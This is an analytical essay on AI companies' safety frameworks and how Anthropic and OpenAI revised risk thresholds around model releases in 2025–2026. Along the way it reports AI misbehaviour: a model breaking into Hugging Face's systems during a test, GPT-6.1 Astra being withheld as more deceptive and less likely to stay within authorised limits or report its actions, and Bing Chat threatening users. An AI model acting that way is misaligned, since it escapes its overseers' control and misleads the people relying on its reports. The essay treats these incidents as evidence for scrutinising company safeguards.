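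Such a change could be easier to judge because the company must estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. If a company had forecast that it would reach the next tier in March and then loosened that tier in February, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask whether the company had reassessed the danger or only wanted to avoid the inconvenience.

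California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on public disclosure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write a framework that covers its capability thresholds, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reports that developers must update their frameworks every year and that some other states were considering similar bills.

| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
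|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level? | The developer, with a written justification | The developer |
| When must it exist? | At least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so possibly after testing | The developer must have a framework that covers its advanced models; the duty is not tied to a round of testing |
| Who can read it? | The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days | Anyone, on the developer's website |
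| How does it change? | As appropriate, with reasons in a changelog, and with a review at least every 12 months | The developer updates it every year |

SB 53 also covers models a company uses only internally, as Stelling and colleagues note, whereas the EU code's two-week deadline depends on a market launch. The difference matters because companies often use their most advanced models themselves before selling them. Ziosi and colleagues say outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use models internally than about public releases.

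A developer that breaks its own framework in California faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to take their promises seriously, but also to make fewer of them. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests than to show that it failed to "appropriately mitigate" a risk. A law could counter this by requiring every framework to contain certain measurable statements, or by setting some of the limits itself. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, the regulator rather than the manufacturers decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

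### Harms that frameworks leave out

A harm has to be listed before anyone can set a limit on it. Most of the twelve companies track two to four kinds of danger. The usual ones are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research.

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026 to examine how companies choose which risks to keep in their own frameworks. He concludes that a risk is more likely to stay if it is severe, easy to measure, easy to audit, and can be addressed without putting the company at much of a competitive disadvantage. He calls the risks that drop out "orphan risks". Anthropic's Fable 5 model wrote the first draft of the preprint, and Maynard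 then spent three days rewriting it.

His main example is persuasion. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it from the April 2025 version, saying that risks of this kind did not fit a framework for preventing specific severe harms. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, which have no published thresholds.

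In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in response to the laws in California and the EU. It covers "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI described its approach to this danger as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had become much more likely in the meantime, and thinks OpenAI covers it again because of regulators.

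That seems plausible for OpenAI, but a single case can't show how often laws bring back a neglected danger. Google DeepMind already covered harmful manipulation in the framework that SaferAI audited. The case is better evidence that a company's definition of severe harm can affect which harms it tries to prevent. OpenAI's 2025 definition had narrowed its objective to preventing deaths, injuries and economic loss. A campaign that used AI to swing an election might cause no deaths, injuries or measurable economic loss, and then it wouldn't count as severe harm, however likely it was. The US nuclear safety goals were similarly narrow, covering deaths but not contaminated land.

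The Frontier Model Forum defends limiting frameworks to a narrow list of dangers. In its report, it says frameworks are most useful for dangers that AI makes noticeably worse, that could cause large-scale harm through a credible route, and that could strike suddenly or irreversibly. It argues that governments around the world generally recognise these dangers, while cultural factors may affect how people see other dangers. Companies also have other policies for less extreme harms. These criteria are a reasonable way to decide where the most burdensome safeguards belong, but a harm that doesn't meet them may have no stated limit anywhere.

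Some harms are hard to fit into a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples, because testing a model's abilities reveals little about them and they are difficult to express as a probability and a severity. For such harms, the best a company can do may be to state an objective in words.

Companies are weaker still at identifying new kinds of risk. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for them before release. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a dedicated effort to find and add new risk categories, but the audited version did not include that promise. Meta did better than most on finding new risks after release, since it plans regular exercises to look for new threats and says it could add new areas of risk to its assessments.

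### The developers' defence

The Frontier Model Forum's report gives several reasons why its members have not set firmer limits. AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers have, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from asking experts. An AI model also has far more uses than a power station, and the same knowledge of biology could help someone develop a drug or a weapon.

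These are good reasons to distrust an estimate, but weaker reasons to leave the limit unstated. The British limit for old nuclear stations was useful to inspectors even without an estimate to compare with it. An AI company could similarly write that it will not accept more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and admit that its estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten. Readers would at least learn what the company was aiming for. The drawbacks are the pressure on the estimate discussed earlier and the chance that the number might look more scientific than it is.

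The report's argument about competition is stronger. If one company fixes its limit at the 2023 level and others don't, it may have to hold back its models while less careful companies sell theirs, exposing the public to much of the same danger. The Forum concludes that a fixed standard may be unsustainable without industry-wide or international rules. This supports a shared limit, which a regulator could impose on every company. It doesn't justify keeping present limits secret, because a company can publish the level it currently accepts and say that it would prefer a lower one if its competitors had to meet it too.

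The Forum says that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for which benefits requires "inclusive public discourse" and suitable institutions, and it does not claim that developers should make the final decision. But its members have an interest in avoiding strict limits in the meantime, and the public can't easily discuss a level of risk that no company has stated.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that vague frameworks may suit companies that are still learning how to manage these risks. A team trying out safeguards needs room to change its mind, and rigid promises can distort its judgement, as Karnofsky has argued. But vagueness is a problem when a court or regulator uses the framework to hold the company to account. A company could avoid some of this conflict by keeping two documents, one with a few firm limits that rarely change and another with detailed methods that staff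 revise as they learn.

Even a company that wanted to write those firm limits would face unsettled questions, such as how to revise its objectives as it learns more about the risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend starting from basic principles, so that a company doesn't have to improvise when its technology surprises it, but they deliberately propose no particular solution.

They also discuss how a company should combine its limits. Suppose it accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for each of five unrelated disasters. The chance that at least one will happen in a given year is 1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 200, which the company may not have meant to accept. Most frameworks treat each danger separately and set no limit on the total risk. It is also unclear whether a company may offset a slightly excessive risk in one area by reducing another. Some industries allow this, but it is harder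 to justify when one risk is a cyberattack on a bank and the other is an epidemic, because different people would be harmed.

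## What Anthropic and OpenAI did when models neared their thresholds

The wording of a safety framework matters most when a company has a valuable model almost ready and test results that give it reason to delay release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been in this position several times since May 2025. Because they date their policies and announcements, outsiders can compare what each company wrote beforehand with what it later did. The dates don't reveal motives, though, because a company that changes a rule just before a release may have been planning the change for months.

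### Claude Opus 4 and the insider exclusion

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. From the start, it linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy. Set beside the company's releases, the main entries look like this:

| Date | Policy | Model |
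|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Version 1.0, with a pledge to pause if safeguards are not ready | |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0, after a review of the first year | |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the ASL-3 security standard | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4 comes out with ASL-3 safeguards |
| 10 February 2026 | | Anthropic places Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating AI research |
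| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pledge to pause | |
| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3 revises the threshold for novel weapons | |
| 9 June 2026 | | Anthropic places Mythos 5 below that threshold |

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway" (Anthropic's report, quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any topic.

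The threshold seems to have constrained this decision. Anthropic could have saved itself a lot of work by arguing that nobody had proved the danger.

But eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (very capable employees working for a foreign government) from the threats a company had to defend against. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. A company that could stop outside hackers but not a skilled employee who wanted to sell the weights might have failed the standard on 13 May and met it on 14 May without changing its defences.

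Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may have been minor in practice, since few companies can reliably stop a determined and skilled employee. But the revision weakened the safeguard just before Anthropic needed it, while leaving the capability threshold that triggers it unchanged. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders could see the change, but they could not see whether the company's defences would have met the older wording.

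### The end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with this commitment. According to Williams and Freund, under the original version of the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

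Two weeks before dropping the pledge, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the main risks from a model with goals of its own and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a similar report on sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

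Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and a second list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, explains that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced models.

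Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much riskier rivals would become. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four rivals' models add 2 in 1,000 each. The total is 9 in 1,000, and a pause by Anthropic cuts it to 8. If the pause also led each rival to take more risks, so that each added 2.5 in 1,000, the total would rise to 10. At 2.25 each, the total would be back at 9, so a fairly small change in the rivals' behaviour would cancel the benefit. The argument therefore needs an estimate of that change, but Anthropic gives no numbers. It also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

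Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has or imminently expects a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this situation. The condition may never hold, because several companies are releasing similar models within months of each other.

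Version 3.0 supports the LessWrong commenter's doubt about commitments that a company can change, at least for the most important promise in the policy. But Anthropic made the change openly. It announced a comprehensive rewrite, published its reasons and kept the old versions online. This is the clearest case of a company replacing a limit, and the easiest for outsiders to recognise.

Unlike the old policy, the new one requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and, in a separate part, explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. This separates evidence from values more than the old policy did, but Anthropic now makes the value judgement after seeing the evidence.

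Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. This is a useful check on that argument, which did more than any other to change the policy.

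### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card released with Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. But it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier, saying the new wording would better track the threat it was worried about.

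In the July version of the policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause at least as much harm as COVID-19.

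A model can help a lot without meeting this description. Suppose such a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 6% with the model and 20% with a specialist. The model triples the team's chances, which is surely significant help, but it doesn't replace the specialist. Anthropic's two findings about Mythos 5 are therefore compatible. If the risk objective is to prevent deaths, though, the increase from 2% to 6% matters even if a specialist would add more.

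An older version of Anthropic's policy had a different threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model found to give significant help to well-resourced attackers would have been harder to place below that threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the attackers differ and Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds again in version 3.0.

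There is a reasonable case for the newer test. A model that summarises scientific papers quickly would help almost any weapons team, and a threshold that every useful model crosses would not separate the models that need stronger safeguards from the rest. But Anthropic had presumably tested much of Mythos 5 by the time it changed the wording. Readers can compare the old and new texts, but they cannot tell whether the results influenced the change or whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the previous threshold.

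Under the new policy, less depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, Anthropic's own plan would have required the company to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and send recommendations to policymakers. The industry-wide list has a much harder requirement, a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. The company has not promised to meet that standard on its own, so crossing the threshold would not have stopped the release.

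This may have made it easier for Anthropic to be frank about well-resourced attackers, as we would expect from Karnofsky's argument about honest risk reports. But it is only one case, and it will do little to reassure readers who wanted the threshold to limit what Anthropic sells.

Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to decide when a new model needs a fresh analysis. Apart from the regular Risk Reports, the policy requires an analysis for a public release only if Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This rule covers models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026. Anthropic had adjusted its approach to these extra analyses in May, in the same revision that changed the threshold for novel weapons.

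### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI has changed its *Preparedness Framework* less often than Anthropic has changed its policy, but it has made more of its decisions under pressure.

| Date | Rules and safeguards | Model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First framework, with four levels of risk | |
| 15 April 2025 | Version 2, with two levels, High and Critical | |
| February 2026 | High safeguards, as a precaution | First model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity |
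| 7 August 2026 | Stricter security; some internal work stops | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it will change the framework | |
| 28 August 2026 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI describes safeguards for Critical models | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | Limits on advanced cyber use | Astra's release begins |
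| 28 September 2026 | | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic followed the same rule for Opus 4 as OpenAI did for its first High model. Each company applied the safeguards for a threshold unless it had good evidence that the model was below it. In terms of the cost-ratio rule, a low probability of danger was enough for them to act.

This worked well at OpenAI's High level because the company had already described the safeguards. Its framework lists dozens of measures, from identity checks on users to limits on which staff can access the weights. If the model had been less dangerous than feared, it would have refused some customers' requests needlessly, and OpenAI would have spent money on security it would soon have needed anyway.

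Under the framework, the company was supposed to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level. A false alarm could delay work on its most valuable product by months, so someone who would readily add filters on weak evidence has a reason to look for a milder response than a halt.

OpenAI chose a response in between. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, better protection for the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. That is a sensible response to an uncertain danger, but nobody could have predicted it from the framework.

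Another problem is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, which are test scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. Its framework gives no figures for them. The phrase also becomes less informative as models improve. If a company can never confidently place a new model below the threshold, which is nearly Anthropic's situation with AI research, the rule will apply to every release. The company then has to treat all its models as dangerous or find another rule.

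One alternative is to announce a lower threshold that serves as a warning. Newman and colleagues report that Google did this with its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model in 2025. The model passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Google said it was accelerating its safeguards because a later version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI, by contrast, had reduced the levels in its framework from four to two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that the lower levels were useful because they gave people a scale for judging how dangerous each model was.

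OpenAI uses a much better-defined version of the rule inside the company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff get an urgent alert when OpenAI's monitoring system detects that an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity, and a mistaken pause causes little disruption. A rule for whole models could also set a deadline and a default response, though that response would be far more disruptive.

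### What the framework required for Astra

For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI wrote the framework. The company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but version 2 was still in force when Astra reached it.

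Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI can say that it had specified the safeguards by then. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the answer is less clear, because some training and testing of Astra continued through August under the new controls, and OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of the model four days before the designation. The framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI added some, but the text doesn't make clear whether the duty to halt also applies to a forecast.

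It is also unclear what would count as specifying a standard. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" criminals from using it for certain attacks, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These goals are much less detailed than the measures listed for the High level. OpenAI published them in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, so nobody outside the company could read the standard before learning that the model had met it.

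In the framework, OpenAI said it would identify a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum score, or "efficacy threshold", for it. The September post gives Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% against attempts to trick it, but no minimum to compare it with.

Without a minimum, one could see a 91.5% refusal rate as good or bad. If a user makes ten unrelated attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the model is 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. For the previous model, which refused 59% of requests, it would be over 99%. These figures overstate the danger because one user's attempts tend to be similar, and because OpenAI also has filters outside the model and can investigate suspicious accounts. But a reader can't tell from the refusal rate whether the model and these other safeguards were good enough together. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*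 had identified this weakness in 2025, criticizing the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards would work.

OpenAI did give up something for safety in August. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and it reports "great cost and delays" to its research. But the threshold can't be credited with all of this. In July, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks because of the breach, and it might have done so even without a framework.

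The threshold most clearly affected monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring its powerful models during tests and some kinds of training. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools such as a web browser.

The threshold probably also influenced the terms of release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the model continues, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI accepted these false alarms at launch and said it planned to reduce them.

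So OpenAI kept the capability threshold as written, admitted that Astra had crossed it, and took burdensome precautions, but it reinterpreted how it had to respond. The rule had seemed to require a halt, and OpenAI now read it as allowing development to continue while the company worked out which safeguards to require. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to follow most of this, but they can't check its final judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

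### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished bar

OpenAI's next major decision was instead to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

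OpenAI had published the general standard beforehand. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can argue that a powerful model is safe in more than one way, including by showing that it consistently follows instructions and shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception. The framework gives examples of evidence against a model, such as trying to escape from a container (a restricted computing environment) or lying to please a user. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contained a principle about controlling side effects and telling people about them. An outsider who read both documents could have guessed which kinds of behaviour might delay a model.

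But an outsider could not have predicted the result. Jain named no score or published limit in the statements that reporters quoted. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, can't have been the limit. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the document in October, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect it. If release had required full compliance, OpenAI could not have released those models.

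The reports suggest that OpenAI may have compared the model with the previous one. It had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning that it best respected its instructions and limits, so a more deceptive successor would have been less aligned. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last would be simple and quite strict, since the standard could only rise. If OpenAI uses such a rule, it could easily publish it.

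Jain also said that for "anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. A model that stops to ask permission more often may get less work done, and one that takes more initiative may do things nobody wanted. OpenAI had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for an assistant that gets more done. That is a value judgement, and the company seems to have made it, or at least applied it, after seeing the results.

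In its two Astra decisions, OpenAI released a model that had crossed the highest threshold in its framework and held back a later one for failing a standard with no published limit. Both decisions may have been right, because a very capable model that stays within the limits set for it could well be safer than a slightly more capable one that doesn't. But anyone predicting the decisions from OpenAI's published thresholds would probably have got both wrong.

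This also shows that a company can hold back a valuable product without a written limit, which is weak evidence against the view that a board with no limit on record will always find a reason to release. The evidence is weak because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that month after a series of incidents and could not have ignored another one. With less scrutiny, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

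Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it. Newman and colleagues had made a similar case after the release of Opus 4. They point out that drugs and food can also be dangerous, and that governments don't let manufacturers be the only judges of what is safe enough. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether companies obey them.

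### Whether the revisions reflected learning

Both companies say they revise their rules because of what they learn. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of experience. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was changing a document that mostly dated back to 2023, and it stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

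The breach is the best evidence for OpenAI's case. The model that broke into Hugging Face was below the Critical level by OpenAI's own assessment, since Astra, the first model it classed as Critical, was not involved. The framework reserved its strongest safeguards during development for Critical models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every test and training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI learned from the breach that a model below the threshold could do real damage before anyone decided to release it, so it would have been foolish to keep the old rules for the sake of consistency.

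Anthropic's review of its first year, published in October 2024, is a less dramatic example. The company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. It also admitted that some evaluations had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Nobody at the company could confidently predict what such an increase would do. Anthropic loosened both requirements after failing to meet them. The second change is easier to defend, because the company had promised a measurement that it did not know how to make.

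Some revisions made the rules clearer. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, which could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, so a model is likely to reach the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose. Even so, it is better to settle such an ambiguity before there is a dispute over a particular model.

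Other revisions added constraints. Anthropic created new thresholds in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. AI Lab Watch, a harsh critic, thought OpenAI's 2025 framework was clearly better than the one it replaced. These examples make it hard to argue that the companies revise their rules only to make releases easier.

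Dropping the pledge to pause, by contrast, changed how much risk Anthropic would accept. It had concluded that its competitors might not stop, and that it should therefore be willing to continue at a level of absolute risk it had previously promised to avoid. It may have learned something about the industry, but it had not found that its models were less dangerous or its safeguards more effective than it had thought. If Anthropic had kept its original limit on record as a separate statement, it could have said directly how much higher the new one was.

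Anthropic now says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It relies instead on written arguments for safety, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good one. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In November 2026 it said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also said it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

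Unlike a list of thresholds, a written argument can take account of dangers that nobody foresaw, but it leaves more to whoever judges it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to assess the safeguards for each release the framework covered, although the company's leaders could act without the group. In the November post, OpenAI says its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group.

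## Evaluators and expert panels that report without deciding

A company that evaluates its own model gathers the evidence, judges it, and earns money if the model goes on sale. Outside bodies that report findings and leave the decision to others could separate these roles, as EU law tried to do with food safety. But these bodies depend on companies for access, and they must still choose what to test and how to describe the results.

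### Mandates, money and access

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before release. METR, the nonprofit that struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, also reviews companies' own risk reports. The International AI Safety Report (2026) reviews published research and does no testing of its own. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 governments nominate its advisers.

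| | UK AI Security Institute | METR | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends or certifies? | Not a regulator, and does not certify models as safe | Gives opinions on risk, but companies don't need its approval | Makes no policy recommendations |
| Who chooses the questions? | The institute, within government priorities | METR, within a scope agreed with the company | The chair and writers, with government-nominated advisers |
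| Who pays? | The UK government | Donors | The UK government supports the secretariat |
| Who grants access to models? | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, voluntarily | Nobody, since it relies on published work |

The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations. This probably helps it keep the support of governments that disagree about regulation, but a government with no risk threshold of its own won't find one in the report.

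METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other ties to them that could affect its independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably come into contact with the companies.

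Companies influence outside evaluations most by controlling access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the reason. The short time limited what SecureBio could find, even if OpenAI influenced none of the results, because a dangerous ability that takes two weeks to draw out would not show up in four days.

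### METR's findings on Anthropic

Two reports that METR published on 5 November 2026 show how an outside evaluation can mix measurements and judgements. They concern how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, whose policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

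| METR's statement | What it does |
|---|---|
| Since October 2025, benchmark scores have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Reports a measurement |
| Faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Interprets the cause |
| "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low" | Interprets the evidence as risk |
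| "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" | Implies a decision |

The first statement comes from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which quotes the main assessment. The two quotations come from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The last one implies a decision because, if Anthropic had crossed this threshold in July, it was already obliged to do whatever it had promised.

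Even the measurement depends on choices. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

A reader can at least compare the measurement with a stated capability threshold, a factor of 2, but the interval includes values on both sides of 2. The comparison also depends on whether the threshold covers the whole acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If the pace rises to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the old pace, which gives a factor of about 1.7.

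The dispute over Anthropic's August report was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but "less than two" suggests that the threshold is still ahead, while "roughly two" suggests that the company should start acting as if it had reached it.

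Readers have much less information about what "low" means, because none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues audited, including Anthropic's, contained a complete numerical limit on catastrophic risk. METR and Anthropic could therefore both call a risk "low" without agreeing on a number.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got the conclusions but had to take much of the evidence on trust, which is nearly the reverse of separating values from evidence.

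Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That may be right, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge of either the danger or the public's interest in the evidence when it weighed one against the other.

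### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against holding regulation to a high standard of proof, because a government that waits for strong evidence may wait too long if companies control much of it. They accept that evidence is valuable, but say the available evidence is a biased sample of what there is to know.

Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. It is relatively easy to train a model not to insult a demographic group, for example, but much harder to detect the subtle associations it still makes. And many researchers work for, or have received money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

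A record without accidents can also be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a 1-in-10 chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still be 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 39%.

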